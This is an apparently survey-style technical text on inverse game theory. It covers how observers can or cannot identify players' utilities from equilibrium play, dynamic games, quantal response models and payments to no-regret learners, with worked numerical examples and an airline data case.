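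Repeated observations can expose the mistake. In this game, only one split of a given capacity has equal multipliers, whatever $\theta$ is. If the players' utilities stay the same but they split the same capacity 60–40 one day and 50–50 the next, the multipliers can't have been equal on both days. An observer who insists on equal multipliers would have to attribute the difference to errors in the data or a change in the players' utilities.

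Inverse methods often assume equal multipliers partly because methods for computing equilibria do. Nabetani and colleagues explain that the usual shortcut combines all the players' constraints into one problem with a single copy of each shared constraint, so it finds only equilibria with equal multipliers. They find the others by charging each player a separate price for the shared capacity and varying the prices. Allen and colleagues use the shortcut both to generate the traffic in their simulations and to estimate the costs behind it. Their method reproduces this traffic well, but the simulations satisfy the assumption by design, so they don't show how the method would do on real roads where multipliers differ.

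Ren and Kamgarpour also assume equal multipliers for their shared safety constraint. Several sets of multipliers can still fit, so they calculate only for games without constraints how well the estimated costs carry over to slightly different vehicles.

The simulated river in Snow and Krishnamurthy's other experiment has shared constraints too. Three firms pollute it, and their combined pollution is limited at two monitoring stations. The Pareto gap fell to zero within 30 adjustments in every run, which they interpret as social optimality. But their theorem covers only players with separate constraints, and they claim only that the river meets the theorem's other assumptions, so a zero gap doesn't establish social optimality here.

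Inverse methods don't need equal multipliers to be computable. The linear program of Allen and colleagues would still be linear if each shared multiplier were replaced by a separate one for each player. It would have more unknowns and usually more solutions, as when $\theta$ could be anything from 0.8 upwards. To narrow that range without comparing the players' utilities, the observer would need a constraint that applies to player 1 alone. For example, if a personal minimum forced player 1 above the amount they would choose freely, the observer would also get an upper limit on $\theta$.

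## What changes when the game is played over time?

In a game played once, a choice affects only immediate payoffs, but when the same players meet repeatedly, it also affects the situation they will face later. A firm may enter a market because it expects a profit this year, or it may accept a loss now because it expects being established to bring profits later. An observer who sees the firm enter has to separate these reasons before inferring what it earns in a given year.

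### Present payoff and future value

In each year, a dynamic game is in some state, such as the level of demand and the list of firms already in the market. If a firm takes action $a$ in state $s$ while its rivals take actions $b$, its payoff is $u(s,a,b)$, and the transition law $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$. The firm multiplies next year's payoffs by a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, payoffs the year after that by $\beta^2$, and so on.

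Economists usually assume that each player's policy, meaning the probability of each action, depends only on the current state. Let $q(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the rivals take actions $b$ in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the discounted total that the firm can expect from state $s$ onwards. Action $a$ is then worth

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_b q(b \mid s)\Big[u(s,a,b) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s')\Big].$$

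They also assume that the payoff from each action includes a random amount that only the firm sees, drawn from a distribution the observer knows. The observer can then infer differences in $Q$ from how often the firm takes each action. With the common logit distribution, the difference in $Q$ between two actions equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. If a firm enters 73 per cent of the time, entering is worth about 1 more to it than staying out, in units set by the size of the random amounts.

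The observer sees only the sum of the present and future parts of the firm's payoff. With a discount factor of $\beta = 0.9$, a sum of 1 could mean that the firm gains 1 at once and nothing later, or that it loses 3.5 at once and reaches a state worth 5 more, since $-3.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 1$.

### A shift that depends on the state

Take any function $h$ of the state and change the payoffs to

$$u'(s,a,b) = u(s,a,b) + h(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, h(s').$$

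The player now gets a bonus $h(s)$ in each state, but pays in advance for the bonus expected in the next one. Starting from state $s_0$, the additions have the same expected total as

$$h(s_0) - \beta h(s_1) + \beta\big[h(s_1) - \beta h(s_2)\big] + \dots = h(s_0),$$

because every later term cancels. The player's total rises by $h(s_0)$ whatever anyone does from then on, so all choices stay the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that changes of this kind preserve the Nash equilibria of every dynamic game, and that any other bonus based on the current and next states can alter them in some game.

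For a firm that decides each year whether to operate, the shift can work like a refundable deposit. Suppose the discount factor is $\beta = 0.9$, entry costs 100 more, the firm receives 100 more when it leaves, and its fixed costs are 10 lower in each year it operates. A new entrant pays the deposit, earns 10 a year on it and gets it back on leaving, so at this discount factor the changes have a present value of zero. The observer therefore can't tell from entry and exit decisions how much entry costs. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), applied work deals with this by assuming that the entry cost, the exit payment or the fixed cost is zero.

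That assumption may affect predictions. The survey reports a result by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues about known additions to payoffs, such as a subsidy. An observer may be able to predict how a firm without rivals would respond to a subsidy, yet be unable to predict how a firm in a game would respond. In a game, rivals respond to the subsidy too, and this affects the firm much like a change in the transition law. The firm's reaction then depends on payoffs that the original choices didn't reveal.

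A real change in the transition law can reveal whether firms face the deposit. Suppose the authorities start withdrawing the licences of a fifth of operating firms at random each year, without refunds. A firm that plans to operate for one year pays 90 at the start (the deposit less the first 10) and expects only $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 72$ back. The deposit now costs it 18, so firms that face one will enter less often than firms that don't.

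Repeated play can also reveal payoffs that a single round does not. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player's choice doesn't show how much they gain from the other's cooperation. But if cooperating today makes the other player more likely to cooperate tomorrow, the player has to weigh that gain against what they give up by cooperating, so their choices provide evidence about the size of the gain.

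### How many environments the observer needs

*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) works out how much must vary before an observer can identify one firm's payoffs. It assumes that the firm's payoffs, its discount factor and the distribution of its random amounts are the same in every environment. Only the transition law, the rivals' policies and any payments the observer knows about may change. In the main results, the observer also knows the discount factor.

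Changes in the rivals' policies can't rule out the state-dependent shift, because under a given transition law the shift leaves the firm's choices unchanged whatever the rivals do. With $M$ states, the shift has $M$ dimensions, one of which only adds a constant to all payoffs. If the payoffs can take any form, the observer needs to see play under at least two transition laws to rule out the other dimensions.

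Changes in the transition law can't make up for too few rival policies either. The firm's choices depend on averages over what its rivals might do, and different payoffs can have the same averages. Suppose demand is high or low, and a single rival enters or stays out. In one group of markets, the rival enters with probability 0.4 when demand is high and 0.2 when it is low. In another group, it enters with probability 0.6 at either level. Now add these amounts to the firm's payoffs, whatever the firm itself does:

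| Demand | Added if the rival stays out | Added if the rival enters | Average in the first group | Average in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| low | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Within each group, the firm gets the same average in every state and from every action, so its choices don't change. Under any transition law, an observer therefore can't distinguish a firm that doesn't care whether its rival enters from one that gains 2 from the rival's entry when demand is high and 1 when it is low. Observing the firm under a third policy by the rival can separate them. If the rival enters half the time at either level of demand, the average is 0.2 when demand is high and 0.3 when it is low, so a firm whose actions affect demand has a reason to prefer low demand.

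Liu and Lin count how many policies it takes to expose all such payoffs. If the rivals have $B$ possible combinations of actions, a payoff that doesn't depend on the firm's own action consists of $MB$ numbers. It stays hidden under a given policy if its $M$ averages are equal, which gives $M-1$ equations. With $E$ policies, at least $MB - (M-1)E$ dimensions therefore stay hidden, and the observer needs this to be no more than 1, since a constant always stays hidden. If the observer knows that $K$ numbers are enough to describe how the rivals' actions affect the firm in each state and for each of its own actions, $K$ replaces $B$. The minimum number of policies is then

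$$E = \left\lceil \frac{MK-1}{M-1} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose there are 32 states and five rivals, each of which is either in or out. Without restrictions on payoffs, $K = 32$ and the observer needs 33 policies. If each rival has its own separate effect, $K = 6$ and 7 policies are enough. If only the number of active rivals matters, and each one has the same effect, $K = 2$ and 3 are enough.

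Two transition laws and this number of policies can identify the payoffs up to a constant. When $K$ is smaller than $B$, one transition law can be enough, because the state-dependent shift usually makes payoffs depend on rivals in ways that the restriction rules out. With only one law, the observer may need more policies.

Liu and Lin's smallest example has two states, two actions for the firm and two for its rival, so the payoffs are eight numbers. The formula gives three policies. Under one transition law, these provide six independent equations and leave two dimensions undetermined, the constant and one other shift. Adding a second law with the same three policies raises the number of equations to seven and leaves only the constant undetermined.

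An observer who knows the firm's payoffs up to a constant can predict its best response to any given rival policy, even under a new transition law. Predicting a new equilibrium also requires the rivals' payoffs. Liu and Lin show that small random payments can also identify an unknown discount factor, without any more transition laws or policies.

Many entry models don't allow the right kind of variation, because their states record which firms operated last year and only demand changes by chance. Liu and Lin prove that two transition laws of this form always leave at least as many dimensions unidentified as there are levels of demand. Economists usually add exclusion restrictions to such models. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) lists two common ones: the payoff from staying out is known, and rivals' past actions don't affect the firm's current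 profit.

### Identified but hardly measurable

The rivals' policies can satisfy these counts while being almost the same. Entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, for example, count as three different policies. Differences this small would be enough to identify the payoffs if the data were unlimited, but with any realistic amount the observer may learn almost nothing about them.

Liu and Lin measure this by the smallest effect that a payoff change of a given size, other than adding a constant, can have on the differences in $Q$ (the smallest non-zero singular value of the equations). When they moved the three policies in the two-state example closer together, the number of independent equations stayed at seven, but the smallest effect shrank in proportion to the distance between the policies.

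The loss of information is worse if a payoff depends on several rivals jointly. Suppose a firm gets 1 when a rival enters and −1 when it stays out, whatever the firm itself does. If the rival's entry probability rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the firm's average rises from 0 to 0.2. Now suppose there are two rivals, and the firm gets 1 if they make the same choice and −1 if they don't. If both raise their entry probabilities from 50 to 60 per cent, the average rises only to 0.04. At 51 per cent the two averages are 0.02 and 0.0004. Let $\eta$ measure how far the rivals' policies stray from a common policy, and let $d$ be the largest number of rivals whose actions matter jointly. Liu and Lin prove that if the payoffs are identified, the smallest effect $\sigma$ satisfies

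$$\sigma \le \kappa\, \eta^{d},$$

where the constant $\kappa$ doesn't depend on the transition laws or on how many environments the observer sees.

This bound holds whatever the transition laws are. Because the payoffs in the example are the same whatever the firm does, they influence its choices only through the states it expects to reach. That influence is at most $2\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the averages, or 18 times when $\beta = 0.9$. With two rivals at 51 per cent, the effect on a difference in $Q$ is therefore at most 0.0072, enough to move a choice probability from 50 to about 50.2 per cent. The argument assumes that the rivals' random amounts are independent, so they don't coordinate within a state. If they could coordinate, the observer might see them match more often without either one's entry probability changing.

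Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. If the rivals' policies are ten times closer together, the observer needs 100 times as much data to measure the effect of one rival with the same precision, and 10,000 times as much to measure a joint effect of two. In one of Liu and Lin's simulations with two rivals, the confidence interval for a payoff difference that depended jointly on both rivals was 3,756 times as wide as the interval for one that depended on neither.

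### American and Southwest

Liu and Lin check how much an observer could learn from real data on US airlines, with American Airlines as the firm and Southwest as its rival. They use 2,204 route-quarters (one route in one quarter) on 241 routes between 2016 and 2019. Southwest is active in 95.4 per cent of these route-quarters. American has 48 payoffs, one for each combination of the 12 states and the two airlines' choices to serve a route or not. To get different environments, they divide the data into six groups by period and route length.

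The resulting equations have rank 42, so the data identify 42 of the 48 dimensions, including some that involve Southwest. But even the Southwest-related payoff difference that the equations should measure best has a 95 per cent confidence interval 52.7 logit units wide. All of American's observed behaviour spans 8.9 units, about the difference between serving a route 1 per cent and 99 per cent of the time. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take roughly 35 times as much information. A model in which Southwest has no effect on American's payoffs also fits the data.

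The situation is probably worse, because some of the differences between the groups are sampling error rather than differences in Southwest's policy. Each estimate of that policy in a given state and group typically uses about eight observations. In three of the five ways Liu and Lin divided the data, Southwest's estimated policy varied no more between groups than it would by chance.

The groups may also contain different mixtures of routes. Suppose Southwest serves 90 per cent of holiday routes and 50 per cent of business routes in every group. It would then serve 80 per cent of routes in a group where three quarters are holiday routes, and 60 per cent in a group where one quarter are, although its policy is the same in both. The assumption of constant payoffs is doubtful too, since jet fuel cost 36 per cent more in the later period.

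### When learned payoffs meet other opponents

Computer scientists call these dynamic games Markov games and the payoffs rewards, and they call the inference of rewards from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the problem by taking one player at a time. With the other players' policies fixed, each player faces an ordinary decision problem, so methods for a single decision-maker apply. Fu and colleagues prove that the observed play is approximately an equilibrium under the rewards they recover this way. But they find that these rewards can lead to undesirable behaviour when a player meets opponents who act differently from those in the data.

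Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the resulting mistakes can lead to losses of order $1/(1-\beta)$, even if the observer knows the observed equilibrium and the transition law exactly. Suppose two hunters choose once between stag and hare and keep to that choice every season. Stag is really better whatever the other does, and with a partner who hunts hare, it brings 1 a season while hare brings 0. As in the one-shot stag hunt, an observer who sees both hunt stag learns nothing about those two numbers. If the observer swaps them, hunting hare together also becomes an equilibrium of the inferred game. Hunters who followed it would each lose 1 every season compared with switching to stag, a discounted total of $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 10 when $\beta = 0.9$ and 100 when $\beta = 0.99$.

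One could accept only rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. This would tie the recovered rewards more closely to the true game, but the observer would have to know equilibria that the players never played, and computing even one equilibrium of a Markov game is generally intractable.

Randomness in the players' choices helps because the observer then sees every action. But from one such equilibrium, the observer still learns only each action's average reward over what the opponent does, as in Liu and Lin's analysis. Freihaut and Ramponi can identify more if each reward is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the player's own action and one that depends on the opponent's, though both may also depend on the state. This is a strong assumption, because a rival's entry this year then can't make a firm's own entry this year less profitable.

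### A leader who chooses the environments

An observer who takes part in the game can create the variation that passive data lack. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who sees it and responds, usually but not always with the best action. In the main example, a ranger decides where to patrol and a poacher decides where to hunt, so each new patrol policy puts the poacher in a new environment.

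To see why one policy may not be enough, suppose the ranger patrols the north with probability $p$ and otherwise the south. Let $\delta$ be how much more the poacher values the north's animals, and let $c$ be the poacher's loss from meeting the ranger. With logit choices, the logarithm of the odds that the poacher goes north is

$$\delta + c\,(1-2p).$$

If the ranger patrols the north three quarters of the time and the poacher goes there half the time, then $\delta = c/2$. Many different poachers fit this, and they would respond differently if the ranger stayed in the north all the time:

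| $\delta$ | $c$ | Poacher goes north when $p = 0.75$ | Poacher goes north when $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 12% |

Observing the poacher under a second policy would determine both numbers. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data collected under a single leader policy, whichever policy it is, can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with probability above one half.

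The leader only needs to know the follower's rewards well enough to choose a good policy, so Bergerault and colleagues measure success by how much the leader loses by acting on the estimated rewards instead of the true ones. Their algorithm starts with a planned mixture of policies to get a rough estimate. It then repeatedly picks the policy that should draw the most informative response from the follower, given the current estimate, and updates the estimate.

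After $K$ of these later rounds, the leader's loss is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and provably no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many rounds. The guarantee also requires a first phase whose length grows exponentially with how strongly the follower's choices depend on rewards. In simulated anti-poaching games, the algorithm approximately matched or beat every alternative tested, including some that learned from a known equilibrium.

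These results apply to a repeated one-shot game, where hunting today has no effect on how many animals there are tomorrow. If it did, the ranger could change the patrol policy the poacher faces, but not the transition law that governs how the herds grow. Liu and Lin's result implies that, if the poacher's payoffs could take any form, the state-dependent shift would remain however many patrol policies the ranger tried. Bergerault and colleagues describe learning in dynamic games as an open problem, partly because the leader would also have to work out which states to explore.

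## What else can settle the utilities when constraints vary too little?

Constraints and rivals' behaviour sometimes vary so little that an observer can learn almost nothing about a player's utility from the data, as with American and Southwest. The observer can then make more assumptions, either about the form of the utilities or about how players make mistakes. An observer who can intervene may also pay the players and watch how they respond.

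### Utilities built from known features

Suppose each player's utility is a weighted sum of known functions of the joint action, which computer scientists call features:

$$u_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \theta_k\, \phi_k(x).$$

The observer knows the features $\phi_k$ and has to find the $d$ weights $\theta_k$. The first-order condition is linear in the weights, so each component of a player's action gives one linear equation. Once the scale is fixed, the equations determine the weights if there are as many independent equations as unknowns. A single equilibrium can satisfy this rank condition.

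For example, a firm sends $x_j$ hundred lorries over bridge $j$. Each lorry is worth more to it if the bridge saves a longer distance $d_j$, and less if a rival sends many lorries $r_j$ over the same bridge:

$$u = \sum_j \Big(\theta_1 d_j x_j - \theta_2 r_j x_j - \tfrac12 x_j^2\Big).$$

With room to spare on every bridge, the firm chooses $x_j = \theta_1 d_j - \theta_2 r_j$. The observer sees one day's traffic:

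| Bridge | Distance saved (tens of km) | Rival's lorries (hundreds) | Firm's lorries (hundreds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The first two bridges give $\theta_1 = 3$ and $\theta_2 = 1$, and the third is a check, since the formula predicts $3 \times 4 - 4 = 8$. In the messaging example, the observer had to change another player's price to measure this kind of effect. Here the observer can measure it from the differences between bridges. This would not work if the rival's traffic were proportional to the distance saved. With 2, 3 and 4 hundred rival lorries, the firm would send 4, 6 and 8 hundred, and all three equations would reduce to $\theta_1 - \theta_2 = 2$.

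The method assumes that a rival's lorry does the same harm on every bridge and that ten kilometres are worth the same everywhere. A firm that ignored its rival would send exactly the traffic in the table if ten kilometres were worth 2 on bridges 1 and 3 and 2.67 on bridge 2, perhaps because the road there is better. The check on the third bridge can't rule this out.

### Weights recovered from a path

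When players act continuously over time, one recording of their play can yield many equations. Molloy, Inga and colleagues, in *Inverse Open-Loop Noncooperative Differential Games and Inverse Optimal Control*, study differential games, in which players steer a system whose state changes according to a known differential equation. Each player commits at the start to a plan for the whole period, chosen to minimise a weighted sum of known features, totalled over time. The equilibrium conditions are again linear, here jointly in the weights and in auxiliary functions of time that measure how much a small change in the state would change the player's total from then on.

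Molloy and colleagues set the first weight to 1, which fixes the scale and rules out the solution where every weight is zero. This assumes that the player cares about the first feature. They then give rank conditions under which the other weights are unique. The conditions fail if the recording is too short or the state never moves. Control engineers call a similar requirement persistence of excitation, meaning that a system has to be disturbed enough for its parameters to be identified from the data.

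One of their examples has a single player, who moves a point from $x = 1$ at a speed $u$ for three units of time and minimises

$$\int_0^3 \big(u^2 + \theta_2 x^2 + \theta_3 x u\big)\, dt,$$

with true weights $\theta_2 = 5$ and $\theta_3 = 2$. The optimality conditions imply $\dot u = \theta_2 x$ all along the path, so the way the speed changes reveals $\theta_2$. But $\theta_3$ has dropped out. The product $xu$ is the rate at which $x^2/2$ changes, so the last term adds up to an amount that depends only on where the point starts and finishes. It is a continuous version of the state-dependent shift in dynamic games. It affects the player's choices only through the finish, where optimality requires $u = -\theta_3 x/2$.

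Molloy and colleagues propose two methods, only one of which uses the fact that nothing after the end of the plan matters to the player. That method recovers both weights from the conditions at two moments, but it would give a wrong answer for $\theta_3$ if the recording stopped before the plan ended. The other method can't determine the weights even from the whole path.

In Molloy and colleagues' larger simulation, based on how birds avoid collisions, two players fly towards each other in three dimensions. Each player weighs closeness to the other, acceleration in each direction and distance from a path, which makes seven weights, one of them fixed. Three moments were enough to recover the other six to within 0.17 per cent. However, they tested the method with perfect recordings and the correct features, and they leave noisy recordings and wrongly chosen features as open problems.

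### Turning odds into payoffs

In a game with finitely many actions, the observer can instead make an assumption about mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but not always. In its most common form, the logit form, the row player chooses action $k$ with probability

$$x_k = \frac{e^{\bar a_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\bar a_l/\tau}}, \qquad \bar a_k = \sum_j a_{kj}\, y_j,$$

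where $a_{kj}$ is the row player's payoff from action $k$ against action $j$, and $y_j$ is the probability that the column player takes action $j$. The number $\tau$ sets the level of randomness. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, players almost always choose a best response, and as it grows, they choose almost at random. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* derives the formula from players who misjudge the cost of each action by an independent random error with a Gumbel distribution.

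Dividing the probability of action $k$ by that of action 1 removes the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_j (a_{kj} - a_{1j})\, y_j = \tau \ln \frac{x_k}{x_1}.$$

An action that the player takes three times as often as another is therefore worth $1.1\tau$ more on average, so the odds show which action is better and by how much. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, the right-hand side would be zero, which is why reversing the sign of every payoff made no difference there.

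The logit assumption doesn't give the observer any more equations. If the row player has $m$ actions and the column player $n$, there are still $m-1$ equations for the row player's $mn$ payoffs. The assumption replaces the zeros in the equations of a fully mixed equilibrium with other numbers, which leaves just as many dimensions of the payoffs undetermined.

The count improves if the game is zero-sum, so that whatever the row player wins, the column player loses. One table then describes both players, and the column player's odds give $n-1$ further equations about it:

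$$\sum_k (a_{kj} - a_{k1})\, x_k = -\tau \ln \frac{y_j}{y_1}.$$

Adding a constant to the whole table doesn't change anyone's behaviour, so $mn-1$ unknowns remain, with $(m-1)+(n-1)$ equations to determine them. The shortfall is $(m-1)(n-1)$. Even a two-by-two game has only two equations for three unknowns, and with ten actions each there are 18 equations for 99 unknowns.

Suppose $\tau = 1$, the row player chooses top three quarters of the time, and the column player chooses left and right equally often. All these zero-sum games fit:

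| Outcome | Row player's payoff in game 1 | in game 2 | in game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| top, left | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| top, right | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| bottom, left | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| bottom, right | 0 | 3 | −3 |

In each game, top is worth 1.1 more than bottom on average, and the column player loses the same amount by playing left or right. But if the column player could only play right, the row player would mostly choose top in games 1 and 3, and bottom in game 2. In game 1, the row player doesn't need to think about the opponent.

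### Features and odds together

Together, the two assumptions can settle the utilities. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study zero-sum games in which players respond by the logit formula with a known $\tau$, and each payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. They prove that the play determines the weights if and only if the $m+n-2$ equations have rank $d$. So there can be at most $m+n-2$ weights, and any feature that is the same for every outcome must be left out, because it cancels from every equation.

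Having few unknown weights doesn't guarantee that they can be identified. In matching pennies where the only unknown is the size of the stake, the players choose heads half the time whatever the stake is, so both equations reduce to $0 = 0$ and the rank is zero. If the payoff for matching heads were twice the payoff for matching tails, play would no longer be half and half, and the observer could work out the stake from the odds.

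In one of Liao and colleagues' simulations, one player had four actions, the other had six, and the payoffs depended on two weights. As the number of observed rounds grew from a thousand to a million, the error in the estimated weights shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, as their theory predicts. In another simulation, both players had six actions and there were six weights. There were ten equations, but fewer than six were independent, so the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, although the play they implied did converge to the true play.

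Liao and colleagues extend the method to games played over a fixed number of steps. In each state, they first infer the total value of each pair of actions from the odds, then subtract the expected future value to get the immediate reward. The state-dependent shift adds the same number to every total in a state, so it cancels from the odds here too. The rank condition can hold only if no combination of the features equals such a shift, so whether it holds depends on which features are chosen.

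They also assume that the transition probabilities are linear in the same features, which makes the rank condition impossible to satisfy. Probabilities add up to one, so some weighted sum of the features has to equal 1 everywhere, and that sum drops out of every equation. So at least a constant stays undetermined at each step. This doesn't affect predictions of play, but it may help explain why the error in the rewards fell more slowly than the error in predicted play in their game with four states, five actions per player and six steps. When the sample grew from 10,000 to 100,000, the error in predicted play fell by 66 per cent, close to the 68 per cent that a square-root rule implies. The error in the rewards fell by only 41 per cent, and by just 8 per cent over the last doubling of the data.

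### When the level of randomness is unknown

An observer rarely knows $\tau$. Only the ratio of the payoffs to $\tau$ appears in the logit formula, so a careful player in a game with low stakes can behave exactly like an erratic player in a game with high stakes. To separate the two, *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). It proves that the weights and $\tau$ are then both unique if and only if the rank condition holds and the players don't choose all their actions equally often. If they do, every logarithm is zero and $\tau$ disappears from the equations.

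Their method first solves the equations for the weights divided by $\tau$, and then picks the $\tau$ that gives the weights the right length. In a simulation with ten actions per player, five weights and 10,000 observations, the true $\tau$ was 2 and the true weight vector had length 1:

| What the observer assumed | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| length 1, $\tau$ unknown | 0.12 |
| $\tau = 2$ (correct) | 0.14 |
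| $\tau = 1$ | 0.50 |
| $\tau = 4$ | 1.04 |

Assuming $\tau = 1$ halves all the weights and assuming $\tau = 4$ doubles them, which alone would produce errors of 0.5 and 1. Virk and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well without $\tau$ as the standard method with the correct $\tau$. But their method was given the correct length instead, and someone studying real players would usually know neither $\tau$ nor the length.

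The assumed length doesn't affect the relative sizes of the weights, which are enough to work out a player's best responses. If the observer assumes a length that is five times too large, the estimated weights and $\tau$ are also five times too large.

### Errors that can fit anything

All these results depend on the logit formula or something equally specific. The general definition of quantal response equilibrium assumes no such formula. Each player adds a random error with a mean of zero to the expected payoff of each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, in any finite game, any play that gives every action a positive probability is such an equilibrium for some distribution of errors. This is true even if the errors must have the same distribution for every action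 but may be correlated, or if they must be independent but may have different distributions.

Their construction can explain why players in the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate 90 per cent of the time. If the other player cooperates that often, defecting pays 1.9 more on average. Suppose the error on defecting is equally likely to take any value between −10 and 10, and the error on cooperating is the same number plus 2, or minus 18 when adding 2 would take it above 10. The error on cooperating is then also equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. Nine times out of ten it is 2 higher than the error on defecting, which outweighs the 1.9, so the player cooperates. The tenth time it is 18 lower, and the player defects.

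If errors like these are possible, the observer learns nothing about payoffs from play in a single game. Haile and colleagues point out that this is worse than an ordinary failure of identification, where the data at least exclude some utilities. A mixed Nash equilibrium normally excludes every payoff table that violates its equations, but once the observer allows for errors of an unknown kind, those tables can explain the play too.

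The exact shape of the errors matters less than their symmetry across actions. If a player chooses one of two actions 73 per cent of the time, the logit formula with $\tau = 1$ implies that she values it 1 unit more than the other, while normal errors with the same variance imply about 1.12 units. At 99 per cent, the difference is 4.6 under logit and 4.2 under normal errors. But if the errors can systematically favour some actions over others, the information about the utilities is lost.

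In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) responded to an earlier version of the result. They accepted that the errors need restricting, but placed conditions directly on the choice probabilities instead. The most useful condition here is that players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, which rules out cooperating 90 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. An observer who assumes only this can rank a player's actions by their expected payoffs against the opponents' actual play, but can't infer from the choice probabilities how much those payoffs differ.

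Haile and colleagues think the most promising tests compare different games, assuming that the distribution of the errors stays the same. If the observer ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs changed from the first game to the second, largest increase first, then for every $k$ the player must be at least as likely in the second game as in the first to choose one of the first $k$ actions. Likewise, if an action becomes unavailable and the opponents don't react, the player can't become less likely to choose any of the remaining ones.

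These comparisons again require variation between observations, and they require the error distribution, as well as the utilities, to stay the same across them. The evidence Haile and colleagues collect on the errors is discouraging. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey tested for a fixed distribution in an auction experiment and rejected it, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted play poorly across the games they analysed. Other studies estimated a new level of randomness for each version of a game, or found that the best-fitting level changed as players gained experience. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber needed a separate level for each player in some two-by-two games. Each separate level adds an unknown to the equations of Liao and colleagues.

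### Paying the players

Payments can measure utilities without any formula for how players make mistakes. If a player prefers action A to action B, and stops preferring it once B comes with an extra payment of 0.4, then A must be worth 0.4 more than B to that player.

Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a method that doesn't require players to be in equilibrium. They assume only that the players have no regret, meaning that over many rounds, each does about as well on average as they would have by always taking the best single action. Specifically, a player's total shortfall over $T$ rounds compared with that action is at most $C\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $C$. Many simple learning rules achieve this, including when players don't know their own utilities at the start.

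Raising the payment for B until the player switches doesn't work with no-regret players, because they respond to past payments as well as the current one. A player who has so far done much better than any single action would have can behave arbitrarily for a long time without breaking the no-regret condition. A sudden switch, or the lack of one, may therefore reveal nothing about the current payment.

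The solution is to adjust the payments continually against the player. Suppose there is one player with $m$ actions, whose utilities add up to zero after subtracting their average. The observer starts by offering 1 for every action. After each round, the observer cuts the payment for the actions the player has just used:

$$p^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(p^t - \sqrt{m/T}\; x^t\Big),$$

where $x^t$ lists the probabilities with which the player chose the actions, and $\Pi$ picks the nearest list of payments that lie between 0 and 2 and add up to $m$. If A is worth 0.2 and B is worth −0.2, the player begins by favouring A, so the observer moves money from A to B. At payments of 0.8 and 1.2, both actions bring 1 in total. If the payments overshoot, the player moves to B and the observer moves money back.

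Over time, the average payment for each action approaches 1 minus its utility. The observer's adjustments keep the player's average reward, including payments, from rising much above 1. A player without regret can't have missed an action that would have brought much more than that. The totals for the different actions average exactly 1, so if none is much above 1, none can be much below it either. To get every utility right to within $\varepsilon$, the observer needs a number of rounds of order

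$$\frac{m^3 + C^2 m^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With several players, the observer measures one player's utilities at a time, against one combination of the others' actions at a time. Each of the others gets a private signal naming an action and is paid 2 for taking it. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so obeying is always better, and the payments keep the others on their named actions almost as reliably as a constraint would. The players must have no regret on the rounds with each signal taken separately, so what they gained or lost while obeying doesn't distort their behaviour when the observer is measuring their own utilities. With two players and ten actions each, the procedure takes 20 measurements. It recovers every player's utilities up to strategic equivalence, which here means up to the shift alone.

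### What the payments cost

Let $n$ now be the number of players, $m$ the largest number of actions any of them has, and $M$ the number of joint actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method needs a number of rounds of order at most

$$\frac{n m^3 M^3 + n^4 m^4 M^2 C^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is polynomial in the size of the game, but the numbers are huge. For two players with ten actions each and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first term alone is $2 \times 10^{11}$, before any constant factor. The size of the game also grows exponentially with the number of players, so ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. Zhang and colleagues did not try to minimize the powers of $M$, and the method may need far fewer rounds in practice.

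Any method needs at least $C^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, because over $T$ rounds a player can act as if their utilities differed from their true values by up to $C/(2\sqrt{T})$ and still satisfy the no-regret condition. It also needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $nM$, because the players' actions in one round reveal only a limited amount of information about the $nM$ utilities.

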